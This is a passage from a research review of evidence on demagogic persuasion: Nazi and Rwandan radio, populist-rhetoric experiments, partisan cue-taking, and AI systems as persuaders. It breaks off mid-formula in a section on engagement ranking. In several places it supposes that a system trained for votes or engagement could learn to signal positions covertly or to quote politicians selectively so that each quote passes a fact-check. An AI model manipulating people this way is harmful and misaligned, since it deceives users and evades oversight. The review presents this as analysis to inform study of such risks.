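German radio offers an unusually clean comparison because the political slant of its broadcasts reversed while the transmitters stayed in place. Before 1929, broadcasts were mostly cultural and educational. The government then added political news that favored it, and it denied airtime to the Nazis and the Communists. After Hitler became chancellor on January 30, 1933, the stations broadcast Nazi propaganda.

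In *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015) found that radio's effect on the Nazi vote reversed after the party took control of broadcasting. They estimate that without radio the Nazis would have won 22.3% of the vote in September 1930 instead of 18.2%. In March 1933, after five weeks of Nazi control, they would have won 41.0% without radio instead of 43.9%. During the second campaign the Nazis were also arresting Communist leaders and attacking Social Democratic meetings. But they did so in places with poor reception too, so this repression doesn't easily explain why the party gained more where people could hear the radio.

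Adena and colleagues measured how many Jews were deported under the dictatorship, mostly after denunciations by ordinary Germans, and how many antisemitic letters people sent to a Nazi newspaper. Radio increased both, most strongly in places with a long history of antisemitism, which the researchers identified partly from massacres of Jews during the Black Death in 1348–1350. In places with a sizable Jewish community and little history of antisemitism, radio reduced both. Propaganda can work without changing anyone's beliefs, by signaling to people that nobody will punish them. That signal might have no effect on people who dislike the message, but it shouldn't make them less willing to denounce their neighbors. Given this backlash, at least some listeners must have been reacting to the message itself.

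Permission was a much larger part of the message in Rwanda. During the 1994 genocide, the radio station RTLM called for the extermination of the Tutsi minority and made clear that the new government would not punish killers. *Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) compared villages whose radio reception differed because of Rwanda's hills, and measured participation by the number of people later prosecuted. A one standard deviation increase in radio coverage was associated with 12–13% more participation. Yanagizawa-Drott attributes about 51,000 perpetrators, or 10% of the total, to the station.

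Much of the effect was indirect. The broadcasts accounted for about 6,000 additional militia perpetrators in villages with reception and another 16,000 through their influence on neighboring villages. Drawing on interviews with perpetrators, Yanagizawa-Drott argues that the station persuaded a limited number of local leaders, who then recruited others face to face.

In *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, Danning (2018) objects that radio reception is a poor measure of listening. About 34% of Rwandan households owned a radio in 1991, but the reception data covered only about 20% of the population. Rwandans listened in bars, at markets and in each other's homes, and many worked on hillsides where reception was better than in the villages below. One militia member spent his mornings on the roof of his shop with a radio to his ear, then told people what he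 had heard.

Danning also points to conflicting research. Nyseth Brehm analyzed the same data for larger districts and found no significant association between radio coverage and killing. Straus interviewed 210 perpetrators and found that local people had mobilized most of them. Straus also noted that the most extreme broadcasts came after most of the killing. Danning tested whether radio reception helped to predict participation in villages that weren't used to fit the statistical model. He reports that removing radio reception from the model made almost no difference, in *Research casts more doubt on the assumption that ‘hate speech’ causes violence*, published by his employer, FIRE, which campaigns for free speech.

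These criticisms weaken the estimate of 51,000 more than the claim that the station contributed to the violence. Random errors in measuring who listened would usually hide a real effect rather than create a false one, although systematic errors could do either. Radio could also have caused 10% of the violence and still add little to a model that already includes many other facts about each village. Danning acknowledges that most of the interview research allows for some effect of radio, especially on the most committed perpetrators. The man on the roof is an example of the indirect spread that Yanagizawa-Drott describes.

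### Why some effects were larger

Wang collected persuasion rates from earlier studies of the media and campaigns. A selection shows that demagogues have no monopoly on persuasion.

| Message | Behavior it changed | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|---|
| Independent Russian television | Voting against Putin's party, 1999 | 65% |
| Pro-government German radio | Voting against extremist parties, 1930 | 37% |
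| Father Coughlin | Voting against Roosevelt, 1936 | 28% |
| Subscription to the *Washington Post* | Voting Democratic in Virginia, 2005 | 20% |
| Nazi radio | Voting Nazi, March 1933 | 9% |
| Serbian nationalist radio heard in Croatia | Voting for extreme nationalists, 2007 | 3–4% |

An independent television station and a government trying to keep extremists out had the two highest persuasion rates. The ranking is rough, since these audiences and elections had little in common, and two studies of Fox News estimated its persuasion rate in 2000 at 12% and 58%. But nothing in the table suggests that demagogic broadcasts persuade a larger share of their listeners than other political media.

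Reach and repetition help explain why Coughlin changed more votes than Hitler's appearances did. Coughlin addressed about 30 million people every week, whereas Hitler's total attendance over six years was 4.5 million, and two-thirds of the places he visited between elections got a single appearance. Coughlin took 20 votes from Roosevelt per 100 listeners, an effect that came from months of regular listening. A chatbot that someone uses every day would resemble this more closely than a single message from a machine would.

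The absence of competing messages probably matters too. Hitler's appearances produced a measurable gain only in the short runoff campaign, when his opponent stayed home. The Nazis and the government before them each benefited from radio while keeping the other off the air. But Nazi radio had a much lower persuasion rate than the government's, so control of the airwaves doesn't guarantee a large effect. The rate may have been lower because the Nazis had only five weeks to use radio and many of the people most open to their message had already joined them.

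Listeners' trust in the speaker and prior sympathy with the message also seem to matter, though historical cases rarely separate the two. Catholics had reasons to trust a priest, but they may also have agreed with more of what he said. Rwandans found RTLM credible and were suspicious of the older government station, which was also less extreme. There is some separate evidence for the role of sympathy, because the same German broadcasts increased denunciations in some places and reduced them in others. A demagogue who reaches everyone may therefore gain less overall than one who reaches only people inclined to agree.

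None of these studies can identify which words persuaded listeners. A stronger radio signal exposed people to Coughlin's voice, his standing as a priest, his attacks on bankers and his policies all at once, and those policies included a living annual wage and a government-owned central bank. Some listeners may simply have wanted the wage. Coughlin attacked bankers in both 1933 and 1936, but in 1933 he praised Roosevelt for standing up to Wall Street, and in 1936 he called Roosevelt's administration a friend to the bankers. Listeners may have found that accusation convincing, or they may have followed an elite cue and dropped Roosevelt because a priest they trusted had done so. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to vary the text and the speaker one at a time.

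## Survey experiments on populist rhetoric and identity appeals

Survey experiments can vary what a politician says while keeping everything else about him the same. Researchers usually invent the politician, write several versions of his message and randomly assign participants to read different ones. Most of these experiments test populist rhetoric, and in some the politician also blames immigrants or the rich.

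### How to separate style from policy

In a vignette experiment, each respondent reads one short text. Half might read that a candidate in the valley wants to cap water bills, and the other half that he wants to cap them because the valley's hardworking families deserve better than a self-serving water board. The policy is the same in both texts, so if the second group likes him more, by a margin too large to be chance, the added words caused the difference.

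A conjoint experiment varies many features at once. Respondents see two invented candidates, choose one, then repeat the task with new pairs. A computer draws each candidate's occupation, policies and slogans separately at random, so populist slogans appear about equally often with every policy. Researchers compare how often candidates win with and without a given feature, averaging over the other features. If candidates who praise the people win 52.5% of their contests and the rest win 47.5%, praising the people has an effect of 5 percentage points.

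Real elections don't let researchers separate the effect of populist style from the effect of policy, because populists combine the two. Someone who votes for a party that attacks elites and promises to cut immigration may care only about immigration.

Dai and Kustov (2023), in *The (in)effectiveness of populist rhetoric*, tested the effects of populist rhetoric separately from those of policy positions in an experiment with 1,004 Americans. Respondents chose between candidates in a primary of their own party, so party loyalty couldn't settle the choice. The candidates' messages paraphrased those of real campaigns. A candidate who took the party's usual side on immigration or the economy was 7–8 percentage points more likely to win. No populist feature had a detectable effect, alone or in combination, even among the 56% of respondents who held populist attitudes.

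A null result can mean only that an experiment was too small, so Dai and Kustov checked which effects their data could rule out. They found that every populist feature changed a candidate's chances by less than 4 points in either direction. An effect of 2 points is still possible and could decide a close race. The non-populist candidates in the experiment expressed opposing ideas, such as pluralism, which treats the people as diverse and often in disagreement. The experiment therefore shows that populist rhetoric did about as well as a rival style, but not whether it works better than saying nothing on these themes.

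Randomization can't stop respondents from guessing a candidate's policies from his style. Fabian Neuner, a political scientist at Arizona State University, asked American and British respondents what they inferred about invented politicians who used common populist phrases. *Populist appeals often signal ideology, even when no policies are mentioned* (Dolan, 2025) reports that Americans thought a politician who mentioned "the American people" was more conservative. British respondents thought a politician who attacked "corrupt elites" was more likely to favor reducing immigration. Some of the apparent appeal of populist style may therefore come from the policies it suggests. A system trained to win votes could learn to use such phrases because of the policies they suggest, and convey a position on immigration without stating one.

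### Praising the people and blaming an elite

The manuscript *Populism and Vote Choice* combines 22 studies from 10 countries to estimate the average effect of populist appeals and of each of their two parts.

| Message | Average change in support (standard error) | Range of individual estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Praises the people and blames an elite | +4 points (1) | −1 to +31 |
| Praises the people | +5 points (1) | 0 to +24 |
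| Blames an elite | −1 point (2) | −19 to +22 |

On average, praising ordinary people and saying that they should rule wins votes. Blaming an elite has an effect indistinguishable from zero, which is surprising if populists owe their popularity to anger at elites. Even respondents who strongly agreed with anti-elite statements barely rewarded candidates for attacking elites (1 point, with a standard error of 2). But praise of the people raised support by 9 points among these respondents, compared with 3 points among everyone else. Perhaps people who already think elites are corrupt learn little from a candidate who agrees, whereas a promise to put them in charge offers them something.

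The effect of blaming elites varies widely around the average, depending on the country and the message. In three German experiments, candidates who wanted to overthrow the elite lost between 6 and 11 points. In the United States, the same idea made almost no difference, but attacks on political parties gained about 6 points. *Populism and candidate support in the US* (2023), the American replication of the German research, found that anti-elite appeals did better than people-centric ones, the reverse of the overall pattern. In France, both kinds of appeal were very popular among a sample of anti-government Yellow Vest protesters.

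The 4-point average for full populist appeals is also less reliable than its small standard error suggests. Five of the ten estimates come from a single research team. The highest, 31 points, comes from an imprecise American study and may be due, according to the manuscript, to the small sample and to how the researchers converted ratings into votes. A true effect of 2 or 3 points would still be compatible with both the average and Dai and Kustov's result.

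A 5-point effect on voters' choices could make praise of the people common in the campaign writing of a system trained on those choices. If half of all candidates in a conjoint experiment praise the people, half of the contests are between one who does and one who doesn't. A 5-point effect means that the candidate who praises the people wins 55% of those contests. The earlier training example assumed the same slight preference, and a tactic grew from 10% of drafts to 45% when the penalty for drifting was small (β = 0.1). Blaming elites would gain nothing on average, although a system trained on American voters might learn to attack parties and one trained on German voters might learn to avoid attacking elites.

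*What have we learned, and what is yet to be learned*, by Tóth, Bozdağ and colleagues, reviews research on politicians' social media posts in Brazil, Mexico, Colombia, Italy and Spain. In that research, blaming elites had a stronger effect on likes and retweets than praising the people. A system trained for engagement might therefore learn to favor blaming elites.

### Winning converts and rousing supporters

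A message can also leave average opinion unchanged by attracting some people and repelling others. A British experiment from March 2022, with 8,890 respondents from a national YouGov survey, was large enough to look for this.

Each respondent first gave an opinion on one of nine issues, including foreign aid and an undersea electricity cable to Iceland. They then saw a photograph and short biography of an invented candidate and rated how much they wanted to vote for such a person. Next, they saw the candidate's argument for or against the policy, in either a populist or a plain version. Both versions made the same central claim, but the populist one added praise for the British people and attacks on elites as useless or out of touch. Finally, respondents answered both questions again.

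On average, the populist arguments were no better than the plain ones at changing opinions on the issue. They worked better among respondents who had already liked the candidate and worse among those who hadn't. Whether the issue was familiar or obscure made no difference. Because the researchers couldn't randomly assign who liked a candidate, the difference between the two groups of respondents may partly reflect the kind of person who likes a politician after reading a short biography. Still, we would expect this difference if populist rhetoric works as an identity appeal, because talk of "we, the people" is more convincing when the speaker seems to belong to the listener's group.

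Populist arguments also made respondents slightly less willing to vote for the candidate, by 0.06 standard deviations. Most of this decrease came from respondents with weak populist attitudes. Respondents with strong populist attitudes were no less willing to vote for him, but not clearly more willing.

This result is hard to reconcile with the 4-point gain in the meta-analysis. Every populist argument in the British experiment combined praise with blame, so the experiment can't show which part put people off. The German results suggest that blame is the more likely cause. The British experiment also compared the populist arguments with a complete plain argument for the same policy, which is a tougher comparison than a candidate without a slogan.

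Populists might instead win elections by getting their supporters to vote. Most conjoint experiments can't detect this because respondents have to choose one of the two candidates. A later American experiment repeated Dai and Kustov's design with 3,502 people and let them abstain, which they did in 16% of the contests. Respondents were 1.5 percentage points more likely to vote when at least one candidate used populist rhetoric, and 27.4 points more likely when at least one shared their position on immigration or the economy.

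The small gain in turnout was clearest among respondents with populist attitudes, who were somewhat more likely to vote when a candidate who shared their policy views used populist rhetoric. Respondents without those attitudes were no less likely to vote when such a candidate used it. This needn't contradict the British result, since people can think less of a candidate's language and still vote for him. But the 1.5-point gain includes votes for either candidate, so a populist whose speeches also bring out his opponents may not benefit.

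*Populist appeals, emotions, and political mobilization* also found a limited effect. A populist call to action persuaded people to sign a petition only if they already supported the populist party, and it did not increase more demanding forms of participation.

These results only partly fit Dai and Kustov's theory that populism is a campaign gamble. The theory assumes that populist rhetoric drives away some of both candidates' supporters. In the British experiment, populist rhetoric lowered candidates' ratings, but the American one found no drop in turnout among the voters it should have put off. If populist rhetoric rouses a candidate's base without driving away other supporters, a front-runner has as much reason to use it as a challenger does.

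Whether an AI system learns to win converts or only to appeal to supporters depends on whose responses it is trained on. Suppose a campaign tests its drafts on its own mailing list. These readers already like the candidate, so populist drafts may change more of their opinions than plain ones do. The system would then write more populist drafts, even though they might fail with everyone else. A system trained on responses from a cross-section of voters would learn from the average effect, which shows no advantage for populist drafts.

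### Blaming immigrants and stirring fear

In early 2017, Hameleers, Bos and colleagues tested how 15,412 people in 16 countries responded to messages that blamed politicians, immigrants or the very rich (*Start Spreading the News*, 2018).

All respondents read a news item in which an invented foundation, FutureNow, predicted that people in their country would soon be able to buy less with their money. The versions differed in whether they portrayed ordinary citizens as hardworking victims and in whom they blamed. Respondents then said how willing they were to share the article, discuss it with a friend or sign a petition supporting the foundation.

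| Message | Readiness to act |
|---|---|
| Praises citizens, blames nobody | No clear change |
| Blames politicians, without praising citizens | No clear change |
| Praises citizens and blames politicians | Higher |
| Praises citizens and blames immigrants | Lower |
| Praises citizens and blames the very rich | No clear change |

Praise and blame had an effect only when combined. Hameleers and colleagues explain this with theories of collective action, which hold that people act when they feel their group has suffered an injustice and can see who caused it. Blaming a second culprit along with politicians didn't increase the effect.

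An analysis of about 7,300 people in 15 of the same countries also measured persuasion. It used the same news item and invented foundation in the same months, so it apparently draws on the same survey and shouldn't count as independent confirmation. Compared with a purely factual story, the version that blamed politicians raised agreement by 0.08 points on a seven-point scale. The version that blamed immigrants lowered agreement by 0.12 points and readiness to act by 0.23.

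"Agreement" here covered only two statements, that the economy would decline and that policy had to change to protect people's purchasing power. Neither mentioned politicians or immigrants, and nobody asked whether respondents would vote for the speaker. This explains part of the apparent conflict with the meta-analysis, because a reader can accept an angry critic's forecast, or share his article, without wanting him in office. Blaming elites may therefore help a movement spread a grievance but do little to win a candidate votes. The rest of the conflict may come from the wording, since in the 15-country analysis every version that blamed politicians also praised the nation's citizens.

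The immigrant message was the clearest test of scapegoating, and it backfired. Readers may have found it far-fetched to blame immigrants for falling purchasing power, whereas blaming politicians makes sense because they manage the economy. A story about immigrants and crime might have worked better. Some respondents may also have agreed with the message but hidden it because they knew that blaming immigrants was socially unacceptable.

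Both explanations predict that the response should depend on the audience, and it did. The immigrant message did not reduce readiness to act in countries with large populist right-wing parties, such as Switzerland and Poland, or among the fifth of respondents who felt most strongly that others were getting what they themselves deserved. Responses to Nazi radio varied similarly, but the survey experiment found only that the backlash disappeared in receptive groups, not that the message increased their readiness to act.

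Blaming politicians mobilized people only in countries where unemployment was average or higher and the populist right was not especially strong. In some countries with a strong populist right, such parties were already in government, which makes it harder to blame the people in power on their behalf. The message blaming immigrants became even less effective as unemployment rose.

Fear is harder to isolate than blame because a message that describes a threat usually also blames someone for it. In *Populist appeals, emotions, and political mobilization*, the populist version of the message made voters report more anxiety, despair and discontent, and these emotions statistically accounted for its effect on mobilization. However, the experiment randomly assigned the message, not the emotions, so something else might explain both the emotions and the mobilization. For example, the message might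 have led supporters of the populist party to take the issue more seriously, making them both more anxious and more likely to sign the petition. A stronger test would hold the accusation constant and vary only how frightening the consequences sound.

Aggressive language may also affect support for political violence. *A populist incitement?* (2026) tested whether populist attacks have this effect in a comparative experiment, though it describes its results as "not excessively strong".

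### Short texts by invented politicians

These experiments expose people to much less than a demagogue's followers hear. In the European study, respondents saw the news item once and had to keep it on screen for at least 20 seconds. Father Coughlin's listeners heard him every week for years. A shift of 0.08 points might grow with repetition, but it might also fade by the next day, or readers might tire of the message. An experiment with a single exposure can't distinguish between these possibilities. Respondents also saw no reply to the messages, whereas a real opponent would dispute the accusation or make one of his own.

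The wording was also mild, because researchers wrote phrases that any mainstream party might use, partly to keep the messages realistic and comparable. A British candidate calling politicians out of touch is much milder than a radio station calling for extermination. None of the experiments tested deliberate falsehoods, flattery of an individual reader or demands for personal loyalty. Such tactics might have larger effects, but the backlash against blaming immigrants suggests that harsher language could just as easily be less persuasive.

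The use of invented speakers limits what these experiments can explain about Coughlin or Hitler, who had devoted followers. This limitation matters less for judging text written by AI, since a language model has no loyal following either. Even so, the British respondents reacted differently to the same words depending on whether they liked a candidate they had learned about a minute earlier, and their feelings about a leader they had followed for years would presumably matter much more.

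## Experiments on following a leader's cues, and whether an AI system can give them

Researchers who study elite cues need politicians with real followers, so they usually name Donald Trump, Barack Obama or Joe Biden. They then vary what they tell participants about that politician's views.

### Why people follow

A voter who has never thought about air traffic control can adopt his party's position instead of working out his own. This is a sensible shortcut if he believes the party wants roughly what he wants or knows more about the subject than he does. He may also follow the party out of loyalty. In this explanation, the party is part of his identity, so he adopts its positions to stay in good standing and argues against anything that makes it look bad.

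These motives usually produce the same behavior, but they should lead to different reactions to bad news about the party. Robison's *Partisan Influence in Suspicious Times* (2021) used this difference to tell them apart in three experiments with about 5,000 American partisans. Some respondents learned that their party supported a policy. Others also read a hint about why, for example that companies set to benefit from a tax change had given large sums to the party's legislators while the legislators were writing it.

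The hint made people significantly less likely to follow their party, even when the lobbying came from one of the party's traditional allies. Pure loyalists should have followed the party regardless. Respondents who read the hint still thought their party's arguments were better than the other side's and expected good results from the policy, so they weren't only judging the policy by what it would do for them. Robison thinks people are also wary of leaders who serve themselves. A fourth experiment's results differed somewhat, but overall, followers seem to care about a leader's motives as well as his party label.

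A trusted leader can fail to persuade followers who already know what he thinks. Afrouzi, Arteaga and Weisburst (2023), in *Is it the Message or the Messenger?*, model a leader's added influence as the product of how reliable the listener finds him and how unexpected his message is. Republicans would learn more from hearing Trump call for increased immigration than from hearing him call for less, which they already expect.

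### Trump on both sides of an issue

In *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, Barber and Pope (2018) ran an experiment using Trump's actual statements, which was possible because he had taken both liberal and conservative positions on the same issues. They randomly divided 1,300 Americans into three groups, according to *Does political party trump ideology?*, a summary from BYU, the researchers' university. One group read questions that mentioned a liberal position of Trump's, such as support for a minimum wage above $10 an hour, and then said whether they agreed. Another group's questions mentioned his conservative positions, and a control group's questions didn't mention him.

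Many people moved toward whichever position they had read about. Those who moved most were strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump, people who knew little about politics and, oddly, self-described conservatives. These groups moved toward Trump's position even when it was liberal.

In a near-replication in late 2018, reported in *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking?*, Barber and Pope (2023) asked 978 people how much they cared about each of 20 issues, then asked for their positions on those issues several weeks later. The researchers scored a liberal answer as 1, "don't know" as 0 and a conservative answer as −1.

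| Republicans who care about the issue | Shift after a liberal Trump cue | Shift after a conservative Trump cue |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.32 toward liberal | 0.06 toward conservative |
| Very much | 0.22 toward liberal | 0.18 toward conservative |

A shift of 0.22 is equivalent to 11 of every 100 Republicans switching from opposing a liberal policy to supporting it. Barber and Pope conclude that caring about an issue weakens the effect of a liberal cue by about 30%. That figure is uncertain because the margins of error for 0.32 and 0.22 overlap heavily and respondents rated few issues as not at all important. It is more striking that Republicans who cared very much about an issue still moved in the direction of the cue.

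The liberal cues had larger effects than the conservative ones, as the theory about surprise predicts. But Republicans who already held the conservative position could not move further toward it, which would produce the same pattern.

The experiment also can't show whether people followed Trump himself or the Republican Party he led. Agadjanian (2020), in *Voters follow their leaders despite what other party elites say and do*, set the two against each other. He asked nearly 2,500 Americans about fictitious bills that went against their party's usual line, giving Republicans a liberal infrastructure bill and Democrats a conservative trade bill. Half learned that their leader, Trump or Obama, endorsed the bill. Some also learned that their party's members of Congress opposed it, and others read other details that should have put them off, such as the infrastructure bill's enormous cost.

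Opposition from congressional Republicans had almost no effect on Trump's influence, while opposition from congressional Democrats reduced Obama's but still left it sizable. Unfavorable details made little difference in either party, even among Republicans who disliked big government.

Agadjanian compares this with Trump's sudden order in December 2018 to withdraw American troops from Syria. In April, Republicans had opposed withdrawal by 35% to 31%. Days after the announcement, they supported it by 55% to 28%, though other events between April and December may have contributed to the change. Republican senators then criticized the decision for a month, with no visible effect on Republican opinion, which was 56% to 27% in favor in the next poll.

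### The same speech in another voice

In most of these experiments, researchers tell participants a leader's position in a sentence. Afrouzi and colleagues instead played real speeches, so they could compare the effect of a leader's words alone with the effect of hearing the leader say them. During the 2020 election season, they recruited more than 13,000 Republicans and Democrats. Some heard Trump or Obama give a speech for or against immigration, and others heard a voice actor read the same speech without learning which president had given it. To check whether merely hearing a president changed people's answers, the researchers also played each man's ceremonial pardon of a Thanksgiving turkey, which had no detectable effect.

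The immigration speeches moved beliefs by roughly 2–8% in the intended direction, and in nearly all cases the actor's version accounted for most of that. The speeches were emotional and contained no supporting evidence, so political rhetoric can evidently work without a famous voice. The president's own voice added something only when he argued against his party's usual position to members of his own party, and in that case it accounted for 44–60% of the change.

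This result probably understates what leaders contribute. The researchers introduced the actor's version as a presidential speech, so listeners still knew that some president had said it, and a few may have recognized which. Still, the result goes against Aristotle's view that the speaker's character matters most. If a demagogue repeats what his followers expect of him, a copy of his words might persuade them nearly as well. He would be harder to replace when he wanted them to adopt a new position, as Father Coughlin did when he turned on Roosevelt.

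### Evidence for smaller effects

The online appendix to *Party Cues and Policy in an Informed Electorate* (Bullock, 2011) describes two experiments, with 6,186 American adults, that tested whether people follow leaders so blindly that a policy's content hardly matters to them. Participants read a news article about changes in Wisconsin to Medicaid, the public health program for people with low incomes. Versions of the article differed in whether the state expanded or cut coverage for nearly 100,000 people, and in which party's legislators supported the change. Switching from expansion to cuts moved attitudes by 21–28% of the scale, whereas swapping the parties moved them by 9–11%.

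The appendix compares these results with earlier experiments, including Cohen's on welfare, Berinsky's on military intervention in South Korea and Arceneaux's on candidates.

| Experiment | Effect of changing the policy or the facts about it | Effect of changing the party cue |
|---|---|---|
| Bullock, health coverage | 21–28% | 9–11% |
| Cohen, welfare | 15–21% | 25–43% |
| Berinsky, military intervention | 5–12% | 12–22% |
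| Arceneaux, candidates on two issues | 4% or 28% | 17% or 27% |

Cohen's result is the best known but the least representative. Each of his studies had between 28 and 79 participants, all students with strong partisan views. Berinsky's respondents read only one to three sentences about the intervention, while Bullock's read an article in which ten of the 16 paragraphs were about the policy. People seem to rely more on party cues when they have little other information.

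Whether policy or party matters more depends on how far apart the policies are. A cut affecting 5,000 people instead of 100,000 would presumably have moved Bullock's respondents less. His cues also came from unknown state legislators, and Agadjanian argues that experiments without famous leaders underestimate how much leaders matter.

Real news articles mention party positions less prominently than most experiments do. Skytte (2025), in *The effect of real-news party cues*, sampled 70 articles about political proposals and removed the party cues from a copy of each. Among 12,177 Americans, the cues had mostly modest effects on opinion. This study is probably a better guide than most experiments to how party cues in everyday news influence people, though it is less informative about a leader who closely identifies himself with an issue and repeats it for months.

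A leader's cue also doesn't stop people from listening to arguments against his position. *Partisans’ receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* (Tappin, Berinsky and Rand, 2023) reports a September 2021 experiment that tested 48 messages on 24 issues. More than 5,000 people who had voted for Trump or Biden saw their leader's position, an argument against that position, both or neither (MIT, *Have we become too partisan to be swayed?*). For example, some Trump voters read that waterboarding rarely produces reliable intelligence, and some of them also learned that Trump had endorsed waterboarding.

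The cues were often stronger than the arguments, but the arguments worked about as well with a cue as without one. For example, if a leader's endorsement raises support for a policy by 6 points and an argument against the policy lowers it by 4, people who see both end up about 2 points higher. If loyalty had made people ignore the argument, they would have ended up 6 points higher. Brailey and Kelly (2024), in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, reanalyzed the data and confirmed the result.

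In two large experiments, Tappin and McKay (2026, *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*) found that giving people information about a policy reduced the influence of party cues, but getting them to think harder did not. This fits the idea that cues are a shortcut, but it is harder to reconcile with the Republicans in Agadjanian's study, who ignored the cost of the infrastructure bill, unless a leader as prominent as Trump is an exception.

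Leaders' cues still affect opinions after the survey ends. Tappin and Hewitt's *Estimating the Persistence of Party Cue Influence in a Panel Survey Experiment* tested this in January 2021 by showing Americans where Trump and Obama stood on five issues. Opinions moved toward the preferred leader by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and about half of that shift remained three days later. The European message that blamed politicians for falling purchasing power moved agreement by only 0.08 points on a scale of the same length. One line about a leader's position can clearly shift opinion more than a paragraph of populist rhetoric from a stranger, although this comparison favors leaders because Tappin and Hewitt chose issues on which earlier research had found at least moderate cue effects.

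### What leaders change besides opinions

A demagogue can also make people more willing to act on opinions they already hold. In *From Extreme to Mainstream*, Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin (2020) recruited 1,600 people from the Pittsburgh area. They told some participants that Trump had won the metropolitan area in 2016 and others that Hillary Clinton had won its central county, both of which were true. Then they offered everyone a cash bonus for authorizing a donation to a strongly anti-immigration organization. Half were assured that their decision would stay anonymous, while the other half had reason to think people from their area would see it.

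Among participants who had read about Clinton's win, fewer accepted the offer when they thought others would see. Among those who had read about Trump's win, that gap disappeared because more of them donated in public, while private donations didn't change. Learning that Trump was popular locally apparently made people who were already xenophobic more comfortable showing it, without making anyone more xenophobic.

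Other people also disapproved less of the donors. In a second experiment, about 1,800 Democrats divided $2 between themselves and someone who had made the donation. They gave more to a public donor if they had read that Trump won the donor's area, perhaps because they thought the donor was only going along with his neighbors.

In *The Trump Effect* (2020), Newman, Merolla and colleagues tested Trump's words more directly during the 2016 primaries. Reading his inflammatory remarks about Latino immigrants made highly prejudiced respondents more likely to find prejudiced behavior acceptable. The effect was larger when respondents also read that other politicians tacitly condoned the remarks. The researchers found some evidence that mentioning Trump without the remarks was enough to increase this acceptance, which they attribute to months of news coverage linking his name with hostility to immigrants.

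Trust in elections can also depend on what a leader says. In *Elite Rhetoric Can Undermine Democratic Norms*, Clayton, Davis and colleagues (2021) showed Americans several of Trump's statements attacking the legitimacy of the 2020 election. The statements reduced confidence in elections among people who approved of him but had no measurable effect on support for political violence.

### An AI system as the source

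An AI system would give a cue of its own if telling people "the chatbot favors the dam," without any argument, changed their opinions. No published experiment seems to test this the way Barber and Pope tested Trump, by presenting a named AI system as taking each side of the same political issues. Existing research mostly attaches the AI's name to an argument or a factual judgment.

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which about 1,600 Americans read an AI-written message on a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some saw a label saying that an expert AI model had written the message, some saw a label saying that a human policy expert had, and some saw no label. The messages moved opinions by almost 10 percentage points on average. The labels did not significantly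 change this effect, although nearly everyone who saw one believed it.

Labels therefore probably won't protect people from persuasive AI text. But the experiment shows only that AI can match an anonymous expert, which is much easier than matching Trump because readers have no loyalty to an anonymous expert. The experiment also used policy arguments. A label disclosing that AI wrote the text might weaken an identity appeal more, because a speaker who says "farmers like us" has to be believed to be a farmer.

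Many users see AI models as politically slanted, which could make it harder for a model to gain influence by seeming neutral. For *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) had about 10,000 Americans judge 24 models' answers to political questions. Both Republicans and Democrats thought most of the models leaned left, though they saw less slant when the researchers instructed the models to be neutral.

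People already ask chatbots to settle political disputes, especially on the social network X, where users can tag the chatbot Grok under a post and ask whether it is true. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *@Grok Is This True?*, found that such fact-checks moved people's beliefs about as much as those of professional fact-checkers. Republicans and Democrats reacted differently when they knew that the verdict came from Grok, whose owner, Elon Musk, is a political figure. They did not differ in this way when it came from Perplexity, a less politically charged competitor. This is the closest thing to evidence that an AI system's name can act as a partisan cue, though respondents may well have been reacting to the system's owner.

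Training a chatbot for approval should work against this kind of influence. In Afrouzi and colleagues' model, a source persuades when people trust it and don't expect its position. A user who noticed that a chatbot agrees with everyone would expect its agreement and learn nothing from it, but a user who didn't notice might mistake the agreement for an independent opinion. Suspicion about motives could also matter. In Robison's study, a hint about donors reduced the parties' influence. A chatbot's maker may earn more the longer people talk to it, and it would be useful to know whether reminding users of this reduces the chatbot's influence too.

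### Borrowing a leader

An AI system doesn't need followers of its own if it can cite a leader who already has them. In most of the cue experiments, participants just read the leader's position in a line of text on a screen. A chatbot can show users the same line, and they would only have to believe it.

A cue that misleads people can be a genuine quotation. Barber and Pope moved people in opposite directions with real statements by the same politician. A system rewarded for changing beliefs could learn to quote whichever of a politician's statements suits its purpose, and each quotation would pass a fact-check. That makes the tactic hard to police, since any deception would lie in what the system leaves out. Leaders who have been consistent provide fewer conflicting statements to choose from, and a living leader can object to being quoted selectively.

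In an experiment on norms, Bursztyn and colleagues changed what people would do in public with one true sentence about a local election result. A chatbot could tell users that most of their neighbors share their views on immigration, or a network of automated accounts could create that impression without stating it. Newman and colleagues' results depend more on the speaker's standing, because respondents were reacting to what a presidential candidate and other politicians seemed to permit. An AI system repeating the remarks under its own name would lack comparable authority to make them acceptable.

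Language models can already imitate politicians convincingly in writing. In *Large Language Models Can Impersonate Politicians and Other Public Figures*, Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2024) had models answer questions from a British political debate program as people who had appeared on it. A sample of the British public judged the imitations more authentic than the real answers.

A synthetic voice may sound authentic without moving followers. Researchers could test its effect by extending the experiment by Afrouzi and colleagues, adding a synthetic version of the president's voice and telling only some listeners that it was synthetic. Listeners who took it for the real president should respond as they would to him, which would matter most when the fake Trump or Obama contradicted his party. The response of those who knew is harder to predict. They would have no reason to think that the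 leader had changed his mind, so the shortcut of adopting his position should fail, but a familiar voice might still appeal to their loyalty. No such experiment seems to exist, and it would be difficult to run ethically because it would attribute a false position to a real politician.

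## What engagement-based ranking rewards on social media

Researchers running survey experiments ask people whom they would vote for or what they believe, whereas social media companies mostly go by what users do, such as replying to a post or sharing it. For years, these companies have shown people more of whatever gets those reactions. Their feeds are the longest-running case of optimizing political speech for engagement, although people wrote most of the posts.

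### How a feed ranks posts

In April 2023, Twitter's ranking system estimated how likely a user was to engage with each tweet in ten different ways, including retweeting it, replying to it and lingering on it for at least two minutes, according to Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. A typical system multiplies each probability by a weight that the company has chosen and adds up the results:

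score = *w*₁ · P(like) + *w*₂ · P(reply) + *w*₃ · P(share) + …

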